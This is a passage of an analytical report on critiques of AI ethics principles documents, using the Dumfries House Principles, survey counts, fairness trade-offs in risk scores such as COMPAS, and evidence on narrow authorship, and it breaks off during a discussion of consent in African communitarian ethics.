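# Critiques of AI ethics principles documents: vagueness, narrow authorship and the limits of better drafting

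## What AI ethics principles documents are and how they are written

An AI ethics principles document is a published text in which an organisation or group states general ethical commitments for building or using artificial intelligence. Most are short and list headings such as fairness, transparency and accountability, with a sentence to a few paragraphs under each. Governments, companies, international bodies, professional societies and campaign groups have issued hundreds of them since about 2016. Much of the scholarly literature on them is critical. The two most common complaints are that the principles are too vague to guide anyone and that too narrow a group of people wrote them.

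### A current example: the Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence, published on 4 December 2026, have most of the typical features of AI ethics principles documents. They began in September 2026, when King Charles III gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House in Ayrshire, Scotland, the headquarters of his charity, The King's Foundation. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) lists among the guests Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar, and people from Anthropic. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, also attended. *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026), written for the host, also mentions representatives of civil society. Before the meeting, a royal official had said that the King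 would convene and listen without giving his own views, as The Next Web reported in *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit*. But *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he urged his guests to keep the technology under human control.

The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions on international affairs, organised the meeting and then ran the drafting. Its announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), describes the process only briefly, saying that the text took shape in confidential discussions over the autumn. The contributors came from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other technology companies, and from government, academia, civil society and philanthropy. At the launch the King spoke of "robust debate, and on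 occasion, disagreement", as quoted by LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Because the talks were confidential, a reader of the finished text cannot tell what the disagreement was about or whose wording prevailed.

The result is five pages long and has ten headings, which appear in full in Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026). In paraphrase they are:

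1. AI is an essential engine of human progress.
2. Prudence makes sense at the frontier, that is, in work on the most capable systems.
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
4. Those who hold power through AI carry responsibility and must answer for it.
5. Humans must remain accountable where the stakes are ultimate.
6. The principles cover the physical world as well as the digital one.
7. Developers should design AI to be safe, honest and transparent.
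8. People should share AI's benefits and its burdens fairly.
9. AI can and should open up fulfilling work.
10. AI can and should spread the benefits of education, especially to the young and the disadvantaged.

Beneath each heading the drafters put a set of "practical implications", some of which are more definite than the headings. One, reported by Thesis9 from Politico's coverage, is that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions in health, justice, education and security. Faisal gives a stronger requirement, that a human must make any decision to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or freedom. An observer could tell whether a court had let a machine convict someone, but a breach of the first heading would be much harder to identify. The burdens in the eighth principle include AI's use of energy, water and land, and the ninth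 extends to protecting the entry-level jobs in which young people start out. Developers must also address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks", a phrase quoted in ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

The Ditchley Foundation, which published the principles, says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system and cannot settle every philosophical question, such as what form AI will ultimately take or how people should see themselves once they are no longer the only source of advanced intelligence. The foundation offers them as values and limits for judging choices as new dilemmas come up. In remarks carried by The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), Hassabis praised the initiative for looking beyond regulation to the values people want to live by. John Lazar, president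 of the Royal Academy of Engineering, also welcomed the principles, but told the Ditchley Foundation that engineers now have to put them into practice, which for him means settling who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

The extent of the companies' commitment is less clear than the headlines suggest. LaCasse calls the companies signatories but says it is unclear how binding the principles are. Faisal notes that the text has no list of signatories and no means of enforcement. This fits better with the wording of the publisher, the Ditchley Foundation, which describes people from the companies as participants who contributed and never claims that a company signed.

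### Who issues such documents, and with what force

AI ethics principles documents were rare before 2016. In December of that year the IEEE, a professional society for engineers, published the first version of its *Ethically Aligned Design*, and most of the well-known documents followed within three years. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena (2019) collected 84 such documents for *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* and found that 88 per cent had appeared after 2016. Companies had issued 19 of the 84, government agencies 18, research institutions nine, intergovernmental and supranational bodies eight, and non-profit organisations and professional societies seven each.

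These issuers write for different readers. A company usually addresses its own staff and customers, as Google did with its AI principles of 2018. A professional society addresses its members. A government may address the whole economy or only itself. The five ethical principles in the UK Ministry of Defence's *AMBITIOUS, SAFE, RESPONSIBLE* (2022), for example, apply to the ministry's own use of AI. International bodies write largely for governments. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019, and UNESCO's member states adopted a longer recommendation in 2021. Campaign groups write to set a political agenda. *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) describes a coalition of conservative, progressive and civil society groups that published shared principles in March 2026 to define the goals of what it calls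 the pro-human movement. The Dumfries House text doesn't fit neatly into any of these types, because a charity published it but companies, officials and others helped to write it.

Nearly all of these documents are soft law, meaning published norms that aim to influence conduct but are not legally binding. Some have more force than others. A ministry can order its staff to follow its principles even though no outsider could sue over them. Legislators can also draw on a document later. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix*, which sets several countries' and bodies' principles side by side, records that the EU's AI Act refers to the European Commission's ethics guidelines. Some voluntary commitments also set deadlines. LaCasse reports that under a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the White House agreed with AI developers in September 2026, companies are to set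 up internal safety teams and arrange outside evaluation by 31 December 2026, with compliance review committees to follow a month later. It is not known what happens to a company that misses a deadline, but outsiders can check whether the deadline was met, while a statement of values usually gives them nothing to check.

### What the surveys counted

Several research teams have studied the many AI ethics documents to find out what they have in common. Besides Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, the most cited are Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*; Fjeld, Achten, Hilligoss and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*; and Corrêa, Galvão, Santos and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*. The teams chose their samples in quite different ways.

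| Survey | Documents | How the team chose them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Cowls | 6 | Recent, about AI and society in general, and from reputable bodies of at least national scope | 5 principles |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | The team's own selection of prominent documents, varied by sector and region | 8 themes |
| Jobin, Ienca and Vayena | 84 | Systematic web search, existing lists and links from one document to another | 11 themes |
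| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | Existing inventories and earlier reviews, with further searching | 17 principles |

The same few topics are among the most common in each review. Jobin and colleagues found transparency in 73 of their 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No theme appeared in all 84, and solidarity appeared in only six. Fjeld and colleagues found fairness and non-discrimination in all 36 of their documents, with privacy and accountability close behind. Transparency again came first in the largest sample, that of Corrêa and colleagues, appearing in roughly four out of five documents. Floridi and Cowls instead took 47 principles from their six documents and argued that nearly all of them fitted the four classic principles of medical ethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice)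 plus a fifth, explicability, which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for it.

These figures depend on which documents were sampled. Fairness appears in all 36 prominent documents but is missing from 16 of the 84 in the wider search. Some of that gap may come from differences in coding, but prominent documents probably also resemble one another more than obscure ones do, because their authors read each other's work. A count from six reputable texts is evidence about the mainstream of 2016 to 2018, but only weak evidence about everything else organisations were publishing.

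Documents counted under the same theme can still call for different things. Researchers read each document, label the passages that touch on a topic, group similar labels, and count the documents with at least one label from the group. The count therefore measures how many documents raise a topic, whatever they say about it. Under transparency, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena found some documents that called for explanations of automated decisions and others that called for disclosure of how an organisation uses data. Some documents presented transparency as a way to reduce harm, and others justified it on legal grounds or as a way to build trust. The three researchers stressed the differences over what a principle means, why it matters, whom it concerns and how to carry it out as much as they stressed the convergence.

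The Dumfries House Principles would pose the same difficulty for a coder. The eighth heading contains the word "fairly", so the document would very likely be counted under justice and fairness. But that heading is about who gets the gains from AI and who lives beside the data centres, while many of the older documents used the word to mean that an algorithm should not discriminate between the people it assesses. The count would rise by one without any new agreement. Privacy, a standard entry in the older lists, has no heading of its own among the ten.

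Even the number of themes depends partly on who sorts them. In the lists reproduced by the Victorian Law Reform Commission, Australia has eight AI ethics principles and the European Commission has seven. The Australian list groups human oversight with accountability, while the European list groups it with human agency. Australia also has a separate heading for contestability, meaning a process by which people can challenge an outcome. Much of the difference comes from how the principles are grouped, so the rise from five principles to 17 does not show that the field identified twelve new concerns.

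### How the texts get written

Companies mostly have their own staff write the document. Google published its principles in finished form in June 2018, in a blog post by its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A company may consult outsiders, but it chooses them and decides the final text.

Governments and international bodies more often appoint an expert group, and many add a public consultation. The European Commission did both for its ethics guidelines. In 2018 it named 52 experts from universities, industry and civil society. The group published a draft that December, received more than 500 comments and released the final version in April 2019. A consultation lets anyone comment, but only on an existing draft, and the drafters decide which comments to act on.

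Citizen deliberation brings the public in earlier. The organisers recruit people, give them background material and time to debate, and then write or revise the text based on their conclusions. The best-known case is the Montreal Declaration of 2018, for which the Université de Montréal held workshops and other consultations with more than 500 people. The Dumfries House drafting was very different. It was closest to an expert group, but many of the experts worked for the companies whose conduct the principles concern, and because the drafting was confidential, outsiders could not comment before the wording was settled.

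This report uses "process reform" to mean improving how a principles document is written, including who takes part, how they deliberate, and how the text is drafted, published and revised, without changing who enforces it. For example, the Ditchley Foundation could have published its successive drafts or put them before a panel of randomly chosen citizens. Giving a regulator the power to fine companies that ignored the finished document would not be process reform, because it would change who enforces the document.

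AI developers have recently begun to write a related kind of document, the model constitution or specification, which states how a developer's AI model should behave. Anthropic calls its version a constitution and OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec. These documents raise many of the same questions about wording and authorship. One large difference is that developers often use the text in training the model, which gives them a direct, if imperfect, way to put it into effect, while the publisher of an ordinary principles document relies on people to read it and act on it.

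Disagreement about principles documents comes down to three questions. Are the complaints about vagueness and narrow authorship right? If so, can reforming the drafting process fix the problems? And what would still be wrong with a document that a well-chosen group drafted carefully?

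## The objection that the principles are too vague

Critics who call AI ethics principles vague usually mean that the principles are not action-guiding, so someone facing a decision cannot use them to tell which options satisfy them. Several faults can cause this. A careful editor could quickly fix some of them, but others come from disagreements that editors have no authority to settle.

### Five faults in one sentence

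Suppose a bank publishes this commitment: "We will use AI responsibly, fairly and transparently in significant decisions about our customers." Many companies have published similar commitments, and this one has all five of the faults that critics call vagueness.

The word "significant" has borderline cases. Refusing a mortgage is significant and choosing which advertisement to show is not, but a £200 cut in someone's overdraft limit could be classed as either. Philosophers of language call a term "vague" only when it has clear cases on both sides and no sharp line between them. An editor can draw the line by setting a sum of money or listing the decisions that count as significant. The Dumfries House drafters partly did this by naming decisions that a human must make, such as a criminal conviction. Any such line is a little arbitrary, but people can still follow it, as drivers do with speed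 limits.

The word "responsibly" is too general. A word can be clear and still leave nearly every option open. A bank could test its credit model every month or every five years and call either schedule responsible. An editor can't make the wording more specific until someone at the bank decides how often to test, and the drafters may have chosen a broad word to put off that decision.

Broad terms also overlap. *Ethics by Configuration*, a 2026 study, used Australia's AI Ethics Principles to classify the instructions that software developers write for AI coding agents. It describes unclear boundaries between the principles, especially among human-centred values, fairness and accountability. An instruction to report failures openly, for example, serves both reliability and transparency. This overlap makes it harder for researchers to count instructions by principle, but it matters less to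 developers, who can follow an instruction without knowing which principle it belongs under.

"Transparently" is ambiguous. The bank may be promising to explain each refusal to the customer, or to disclose what data it collects. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena found both meanings in the documents they counted under transparency. This fault is the easiest to fix, because the editor can ask the drafters which meaning they intended and write it down, using two sentences if they meant both.

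Defining "fairly" would not end the argument over what it means. In 1956 the British philosopher W. B. Gallie gave the name "essentially contested concepts" to ideas such as democracy, art and social justice, whose proper use people dispute endlessly, with good arguments on several sides. Such a concept expresses approval, so people compete to apply it to what they favour. It has several parts, which reasonable people weigh differently, and its use can change with circumstances. Each side also knows that others use the term differently, and defends its own use against theirs. Confusion over an ambiguous word such as "bank" ends once people notice that one means a lender and the other the side of a river, but people who disagree about whether a fair tax takes the same share of everyone's income will still disagree after defining their terms.

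Gallie also required that rival uses of a concept derive from a common exemplar, which keeps the parties arguing about the same thing. Fairness probably does not meet this condition, since nobody can point to an original case from which every view of it descends. Critics of AI principles need only the looser sense of a contested concept, one whose correct meaning is open to lasting and reasonable dispute. An editor can make the text clearer by defining such a word, but people who hold a different view may then refuse to sign the document.

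The bank's sentence also gives no guidance on conflicts between principles. Fully explaining why one customer was refused might reveal information about other customers, or show fraudsters how to get past the model. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) cites the tension between transparency and privacy as one that critics say these documents leave unresolved. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), which deals with AI systems that people talk to as if they were human, gives harder cases. Protecting a user's physical safety may conflict with respecting their autonomy, and affirming a marginalised user's identity may conflict with the duty not to confirm a false belief about their circumstances.

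*(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) reports that software engineers are generally familiar with the principles but still have trouble applying them. It points to conflicts where it is unclear which principle takes precedence. A fixed ranking, even if the drafters could agree on one, would give bad answers in some cases. If privacy always came before safety, a hospital could not share the records that would expose a dangerous fault in a device.

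So an editor working alone could fix "transparently" and, less precisely, "significant". Before the other three faults can be fixed, someone has to decide what the bank owes its customers.

### Agreement on the word

The best-known argument about contested concepts in AI principles comes from *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, by Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute (2019). Mittelstadt starts from the range of people and uses that the documents try to cover. AI serves courts, insurers, hospitals and advertisers, whose interests differ, so the values they share can be stated only in very abstract words such as "fair" and "dignity". People can sincerely and rationally interpret these words differently, depending on their political and philosophical beliefs, and the interpretations call for different things in practice. The differences become clear only when someone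 tries to build or test a system. Until then, a list of signatures can look like a consensus even if the signatories have only compromised on wording.

Mittelstadt then argues that wide support for a principle does not carry over to the narrower norms used to apply it. Specification means turning a general principle into a norm that sets out who must do what, and in which circumstances. Each step involves a fresh choice, so the norm cannot simply be deduced from the principle. Suppose a court, a hospital and a lender all endorse fairness, and the lender then decides that fairness means approving the same share of applicants from every ethnic group. That may be a good policy, but the lender cannot defend it by citing the court's and the hospital's support for fairness, because neither agreed to that policy. Mittelstadt adds that no universally accepted ranking of principles exists to settle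 conflicts between the resulting norms. Developers end up specifying the contested terms as they see fit.

This argument is mainly conceptual. Mittelstadt gives no example of signatories discovering that they had meant different things, although the differences that Jobin and colleagues found between documents make such discoveries likely. The argument also doesn't establish how much people disagree about what the shared words mean. Almost everyone would call it unfair for a bank to refuse loans because its manager dislikes the applicants' religion, so the word "fairness" does express some agreement about extreme cases. People disagree most about the cases in the middle, where a developer is most likely to want guidance.

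Mittelstadt concedes that open wording can, at best, leave room for people to specify a principle to suit its context. Defenders of general principles build on this point. *Situating Vulnerability*, for example, treats the objection as a reason to specify principles more carefully rather than give them up.

In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Luke Munn (2022) of Western Sydney University calls the principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. Only "meaningless" concerns their wording. Munn's first example is beneficence, or doing good, which the Montreal Declaration expresses as the well-being of all sentient creatures. AI helps people communicate and do business, but it also adds to carbon emissions and environmental damage, so it serves some creatures at the expense of others. The second example is sustainability. Advocates of free trade and deregulation can say that prosperity sustains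 life, and even the oil and gas industry promotes its use of AI as sustainable. The third is privacy, which has had many competing definitions for years.

These examples have different faults. Promoting "the well-being of all creatures" would benefit some and harm others, and a more exact definition of well-being would not remove that conflict. "Sustainability" is both very general and contested. Much of the trouble with "privacy" is ambiguity, which a drafter could reduce by naming the interest at stake, such as control over one's medical records. None of the three terms is literally meaningless. For example, people who argue over whether an oil company's use of AI is sustainable understand one another well enough to disagree.

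Munn makes a stronger argument about who gains from loose wording. The philosopher Luciano Floridi had warned that developers might go "ethics shopping", picking easy norms from different frameworks. Munn replies that they may not need to, because a company can define a word like "justice" to match the product features and business goals it has already chosen. The company can then report that it follows its principles without having changed anything. Tighter wording would make this harder, but drafters may not want it. Munn quotes a member of the European group who complained that its guidelines were "deliberately vague".

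### When two fair standards cannot both hold

Fairness in prediction is the clearest case of a contested term, because the disagreement can be reduced to arithmetic. A court might use a risk score to flag people likely to reoffend. It could test the score on two groups of 1,000 people each and later count who reoffended.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| People the score flags | 500 | 200 |
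| Flagged people who reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged people who do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Share of flags that prove right | 60% | 60% |
| Share of reoffenders the score catches | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders the score wrongly flags | 40% | 10% |

Two people could read the table correctly and disagree about whether the score is fair. A judge could call it fair because a flagged person has a 60 per cent chance of reoffending in either group, and the score catches the same share of reoffenders in each. A member of group A who was never going to reoffend could call it unfair because they were four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as a non-reoffender in group B.

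The gap does not come from a badly built score. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed in 2017 that the rates are tied together by an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

**FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)**

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the score does not flag, so 1 − FNR is the share it flags. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders the score flags.

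The identity follows from counting flags. Multiplying p by 1 − FNR gives the correct flags as a share of the whole group. Each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones, or two wrong flags for every three correct ones in this example. Dividing the wrong flags, also as a share of the group, by the share of people who do not reoffend, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate. For group A the result is 1 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 40 per cent. For group B it is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 10 per cent. The whole gap comes from the difference in p, since the groups are otherwise the same.

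Closing the gap in wrong flags creates a gap in the share of reoffenders caught. Suppose the court insists on wrongly flagging only 10 per cent of non-reoffenders in group A, while keeping flags right 60 per cent of the time. That allows 50 wrong flags and 75 right ones, so the score would catch only 15 per cent of group A's 500 reoffenders, compared with 60 per cent of group B's. When groups reoffend at different rates, no score that wrongly flags some people and catches at least some reoffenders can equalise all three measures.

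The instruction "be fair" does not specify which measure the court should equalise. People who favour equal accuracy argue that a flag should mean the same thing whoever receives it, since otherwise the judge will misread it for one group. Those who favour equal false positive rates can argue that people who have done nothing further wrong should not face a higher risk of being wrongly flagged because of the group they belong to. Critics reply that a false positive rate depends on the make-up of the group, so it can differ between groups even when the score treats people with the same evidence against them alike. These are moral arguments, and more data would not settle them.

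In the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, each side applied a different standard of fairness. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that in Broward County, Florida, COMPAS had rated as higher risk about 45 per cent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with about 23 per cent of the white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, answered that the ratings were about equally accurate for Black and white defendants. Both claims were true of the same scores. Both also relied on records of new arrests or charges, and police do not catch offenders in every neighbourhood at the same rate, so someone could accept either standard and still object to the figures used to apply it.

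Even a writer who chooses one measure of fairness may leave its meaning open. In *Introduction*, the opening piece of a journal issue on AI, Buddeberg and Molnár-Gábor (2026) summarise an article in which Wilfried Hinsch argues that only equal predictive values across demographic groups can measure the procedural fairness of a computation. If "predictive values" refers only to the share of flags that are correct, the score in the example passes. But statisticians also use a negative predictive value, the share of people without a flag who do not reoffend, which is 60 per cent in group A and 90 per cent in group B. To raise group A's value to 90 per cent while keeping 60 per cent of its flags correct, the score would have to flag 800 of the group's members. It would then wrongly flag 320 of the group's 500 non-reoffenders, or 64 per cent, so the broader reading of Hinsch's standard would widen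 the gap in wrongful flags.

The example also bears on Munn's objection to a claim by Thilo Hagendorff, himself a critic of AI ethics guidelines, that for privacy and fairness "technical fixes can be or have already been developed". Munn finds it stunning that anyone could treat such contested matters as nearly resolved. Engineers can adjust a score to meet a chosen standard of fairness, within the limits of the score's accuracy, but someone must first choose the standard, and a commitment to fairness does not specify which one.

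### What would count as failing?

Raphael Max proposed a test in 2026 that does not require everyone to agree. For Max, a normative concept is useful only if it is definite enough to support criticism, which means people can work out from it what would satisfy it and what would violate it. Its users must also face trade-offs. A list of values that implies an organisation can maximise all of them at once offers what Max calls a "moral free lunch". The risk score is an exact example, since a court could not keep a promise to be fair in every sense of the word.

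A norm can pass this test and still be controversial. If the court promised to keep false positive rates within two percentage points of each other, supporters of equal accuracy would object, but everyone could check whether the court had kept the promise. Max also asks what assumptions about feasibility, measurement, institutional incentives and human behaviour lie behind a norm. When those assumptions are unstated or too optimistic, Max argues, the guidance becomes aspirational and can even be irresponsible.

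One might reply that useful norms often fail the first part of the test. The law requires drivers to take reasonable care, and no statute lists everything that counts as reasonable. But courts have decided many cases by applying that phrase, and a driver's lawyer can look them up. Few principles documents have anyone to build up such a record, so their wording matters more.

The eighth Dumfries House heading, that people should share AI's benefits and burdens fairly, is a good test of the objection. A data centre outside a town in a dry region might take land and water, employ a few dozen people and pay local taxes, while most of the people who use the AI live far away. Someone who thinks fairness means compensation will be satisfied if the taxes make up for what the town has lost. Someone who thinks neighbours should share in the gains will also want part of the profits to go to the town.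 A third person may think users should carry the burdens of what they use, and so object to putting the centre in a dry town at all. The heading by itself gives no reason to prefer any of these views, so a company could satisfy it on one reading and breach it on another.

The heading does rule out some outcomes, though. If the town's wells ran dry and it received nothing in return, all three people would call that unfair. The heading therefore passes Max's test in extreme cases but fails it in the ordinary ones that a planning officer is likely to see. Protecting the town may also mean building fewer data centres, or building more slowly, while the first heading describes AI as an essential engine of human progress. Neither heading specifies how much progress to give up for how much water. Even under an agreed standard, nobody could prove a breach unless someone published how much water the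 centre takes and who gains from it.

The requirement that a human make any decision to convict is much less vague. A court that let a machine convict a defendant would plainly violate it. It is less clear whether a judge who approves the machine's recommendation after ten seconds' thought would violate it, but an editor could deal with that case by requiring the judge to hear the evidence and give reasons.

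### How a qualifier weakens a promise

A few words can also undo a definite commitment. On 9 November 2026 six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text published by the French president's office, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), opens with an appeal for "tangible and immediate results" and refers to the "absolute necessity" of rigorous evaluation standards. But *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories committed to outside testing of AI models "where appropriate".

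If a company promises outside testing of its frontier models "where appropriate", releasing one without an outside test does not by itself break the promise. A critic must also show that a test would have been appropriate, and the phrase doesn't set a standard for that or settle who is to judge. If the company judges for itself, it could have outsiders test nine harmless models, keep them away from the one dangerous model, and claim to have kept its promise every time. The promise still has a little force, since a company that never found testing appropriate would look absurd, but it would be very hard to show that a single release was a breach.

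Some exceptions are sensible. A company that corrects a spelling mistake in a chatbot's menu does not need outside testers, and it may be hard to find outsiders with permission to see some military systems. A drafter could name those exceptions, or require a company to publish its reasons whenever it skips a test, so that critics could argue about those reasons. The first of the Call's main commitments is loose in another way. Policymakers, researchers and developers are "committed to establishing a common framework" for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, but the Call sets no deadlines, so a signatory that has established nothing after two years can say that the work continues.

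The French group CeSIA objected that the Call lacks enforcement. Penalties would not make "where appropriate" less vague, so a regulator would still have to work out what the company had promised. Deleting the phrase would make the promise clearer, but it would lose any company that had insisted on the phrase as a condition of signing.

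## The objection that too few kinds of people write them

Another common complaint about AI ethics principles is that the people who write them are too much alike. They come from rich countries, many work for governments or technology companies, and most are men. The available counts broadly support this complaint, but they leave a lot unmeasured.

### Where the documents come from

Two of the surveys give detailed counts by country. Jobin and colleagues stopped searching in April 2019, and Corrêa and colleagues published their larger collection in 2023.

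| Location of the issuer | Jobin and colleagues (84 documents) | Corrêa and colleagues (200 documents) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 58 |
| United Kingdom | 14 | 24 |
| Germany | 3 | 20 |
| Canada | 1 | 11 |
| Japan | 4 | 8 |
| China | 0 | 11 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Latin America | 0 | 7 |
| Africa | 0 | 1 |

Most of the remaining documents came from other European countries, the EU and international bodies. In the larger sample, Western Europe and North America account for 132 of the 200 documents, about two-thirds. Fjeld and colleagues included documents from Latin America, China and India, but they chose documents partly for variety, so a count by region would mostly reflect their selection criteria. Specialised guidelines follow a similar pattern. *AI Through Ethical Lenses* reviewed eight sets of guidelines on AI in healthcare and found that two came from intergovernmental organisations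 and six from high-income countries.

The way the teams searched explains part of the imbalance. Jobin and colleagues accepted documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, but they searched Google using only English phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI". Following links also favoured documents that other authors had already noticed. Corrêa's team could read Spanish and Portuguese and found seven Latin American documents, where the earlier search had found none. It started from two existing inventories, one kept by the German organisation AlgorithmWatch and the other by researchers in Beijing, which may help explain the jumps for Germany and China. Neither team covered documents available only in Chinese, Arabic, Hindi or Swahili.

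Corrêa and colleagues doubt their own survey's coverage for similar reasons. Researchers in China published 102,161 papers on AI in 2019, compared with 74,386 from the United States, yet the sample has five times as many American documents as Chinese ones. Only one document came from Africa, although 17 of the African Union's 55 member states had laws on data protection and privacy. African debate about AI also takes place in academic work, which the survey excluded. Barrett and colleagues (2025) analysed 50 such texts from African philosophy, information ethics and computing research. The single African document in the survey therefore shows how rarely African institutions publish this kind of document in a form that the searchers could find. That still matters, because a company looking for principles to copy is more likely to find a published list than a philosophy article.

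The issuer's country is also only a rough guide to who wrote a document. A survey that counts documents by the issuer's country would list the Dumfries House Principles as British, although people from several American companies contributed. All 193 UNESCO member states endorsed its recommendation, but the survey would not count it for any country.

### Who the authors are

Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, found that women made up 41.7 per cent of named authors across 22 major guidelines. The share falls to 31.3 per cent without the four reports from the AI Now Institute, a New York research centre led by women. In guidelines from FAT ML, a group of researchers working on fairness in machine learning, 7.7 per cent of named authors were women.

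For the larger sample, Corrêa and colleagues used software that estimates gender from a first name and a likely nationality. It classed 549 names as male and 281, about a third, as female. The software makes mistakes and has only two gender categories. A third is well short of half, but it is higher than women's share of American computer science degrees, which is 18 per cent according to the same survey. A bigger problem is that 132 of the 200 documents named no author, so nobody knows whether their writers were a similar mix.

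None of these teams counted authors by race, class, age, disability or religion, or found out whether any author had ever lost a job or a loan because of an algorithm. Hagendorff writes that a small group of predominantly white men determines how AI systems are designed, but that describes the industry and is not a count of guideline authors. A list of names also doesn't show who drafted the text, who read it once and approved it, and who objected and was overruled.

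### Knowledge, legitimacy and self-interest

Critics object to narrow authorship on grounds of missing knowledge, self-interest and missing legitimacy, often without distinguishing them. Dotan's *Focus on the Process* moves within a paragraph from the authors' limited perspectives to the interests of men in the Global North, and then to the danger of subjecting whole populations to an elite's principles. These are separate problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

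People left out of the drafting may know of harms that the authors missed. Carman and Rosman give an example from disaster relief in *Should we trust machines?*. Researchers have used mobile phone records to estimate how many people were in an area before and after a disaster. Vulnerable people are less likely to have phones, so the estimate may leave out those who most need help. Someone who lives in the area could have pointed this out without being an author, and a drafter could also have learned it from an interview or an article. Such details also don't fit easily in a document of ten headings, since "AI should be fair" would read the same whether or not its authors knew about the phones. Local knowledge matters more when someone turns that heading into a rule for relief agencies.

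A document could also lack legitimacy even if its authors had missed nothing. A rule or rule-maker is legitimate when the people affected have a reason to accept it whether or not the rule is a good one. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that designing AI around a single moral doctrine would impose values on people who disagree with it. Even if a committee in Brussels wrote exactly the principles that Kenyans would have chosen, Kenyans could still object that nobody had asked them.

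Even if the committee's principles bind no one in Kenya, Kenyans may have to live with systems that companies build to those principles, and legislators sometimes borrow from soft law. A varied panel would not necessarily solve the problem, because legitimacy depends more on who authorised the authors, and who can hold them to account, than on what the authors are like. A Kenyan philosopher whom a company picks for its panel has no authority to accept terms on behalf of other Kenyans, while an elected government has some authority even if its ministers all have similar backgrounds.

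The suspicion that authors favour themselves is easier to test, because it implies that companies, governments and non-profits will write different things. In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) compared 27 proposals, ten from industry, four from governments and 13 from universities, non-profits and other non-governmental organisations. They chose keywords for ten topics, such as "bias" and "justice" for fairness, added words that tend to appear in similar contexts in news articles, and compared how often each group used them. Companies mentioned collaboration more than the others, and privacy and security less. Governments mentioned security more, but they mentioned accountability significantly less than the academic and non-profit group did. The researchers guess that companies avoid privacy and security because these are sensitive subjects for them.

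The result fits the suspicion, but the groups are small and oddly composed. Two of the four government documents came from the same Japanese ministry. The academic and non-profit group includes the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, and the Partnership on AI, whose members include Amazon, Google and Facebook. Comparing three pairs of groups on ten topics gives 30 comparisons, and one or two would pass the usual 5 per cent significance test by chance. Keywords can also mislead. Zeng and colleagues point out that "race" means an arms race in one document and ethnicity in another.

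Jobin and colleagues, who read their documents in full, found that mainly data protection offices and non-profits proposed audits to improve transparency, while mostly the private sector suggested technical solutions. The difference matters because a technical solution can leave a company checking itself, without the outside check that an audit provides. Data protection offices also have an interest, since audits give them work. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) reports that the principles written by industry left out the regulation of AI entirely, along with jobs and environmental sustainability. But it also reports that Google and DeepMind had renounced work on AI weapons, which most other issuers had not done. Google dropped its pledge in 2025.

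Either self-interest or limited expertise could explain these gaps. A company's engineers may leave out regulation because they know more about software than about law. But if self-interest is the cause, having a more varied group of employees write the document would not remove it, because they would all still work for the company.

### Autonomy and African communitarian ethics

These arguments are stronger if authors from elsewhere would have written different principles. Carman and Rosman, who work at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, doubt that the existing ones are universal. Their example is the framework that *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) built from six earlier documents. All 13 of its authors worked in Europe or the United States. One of its five principles is respect for autonomy, which critics in medical ethics had already said fails to do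 justice to the communitarian values common across Africa. Carman and Rosman complain that the people who write AI frameworks hardly acknowledge that such a conflict could exist.

The conflict arises in practice. *South African traditional values and beliefs regarding informed consent*, an interview study, quotes a medical researcher who worked in rural KwaZulu-Natal. She said that the grandmother and the father had to give permission before she could talk to a mother and child, and that the mother could not volunteer on her own. A company that collected health data there through a consent button on each person's phone would bypass the relatives whose permission the community expects.

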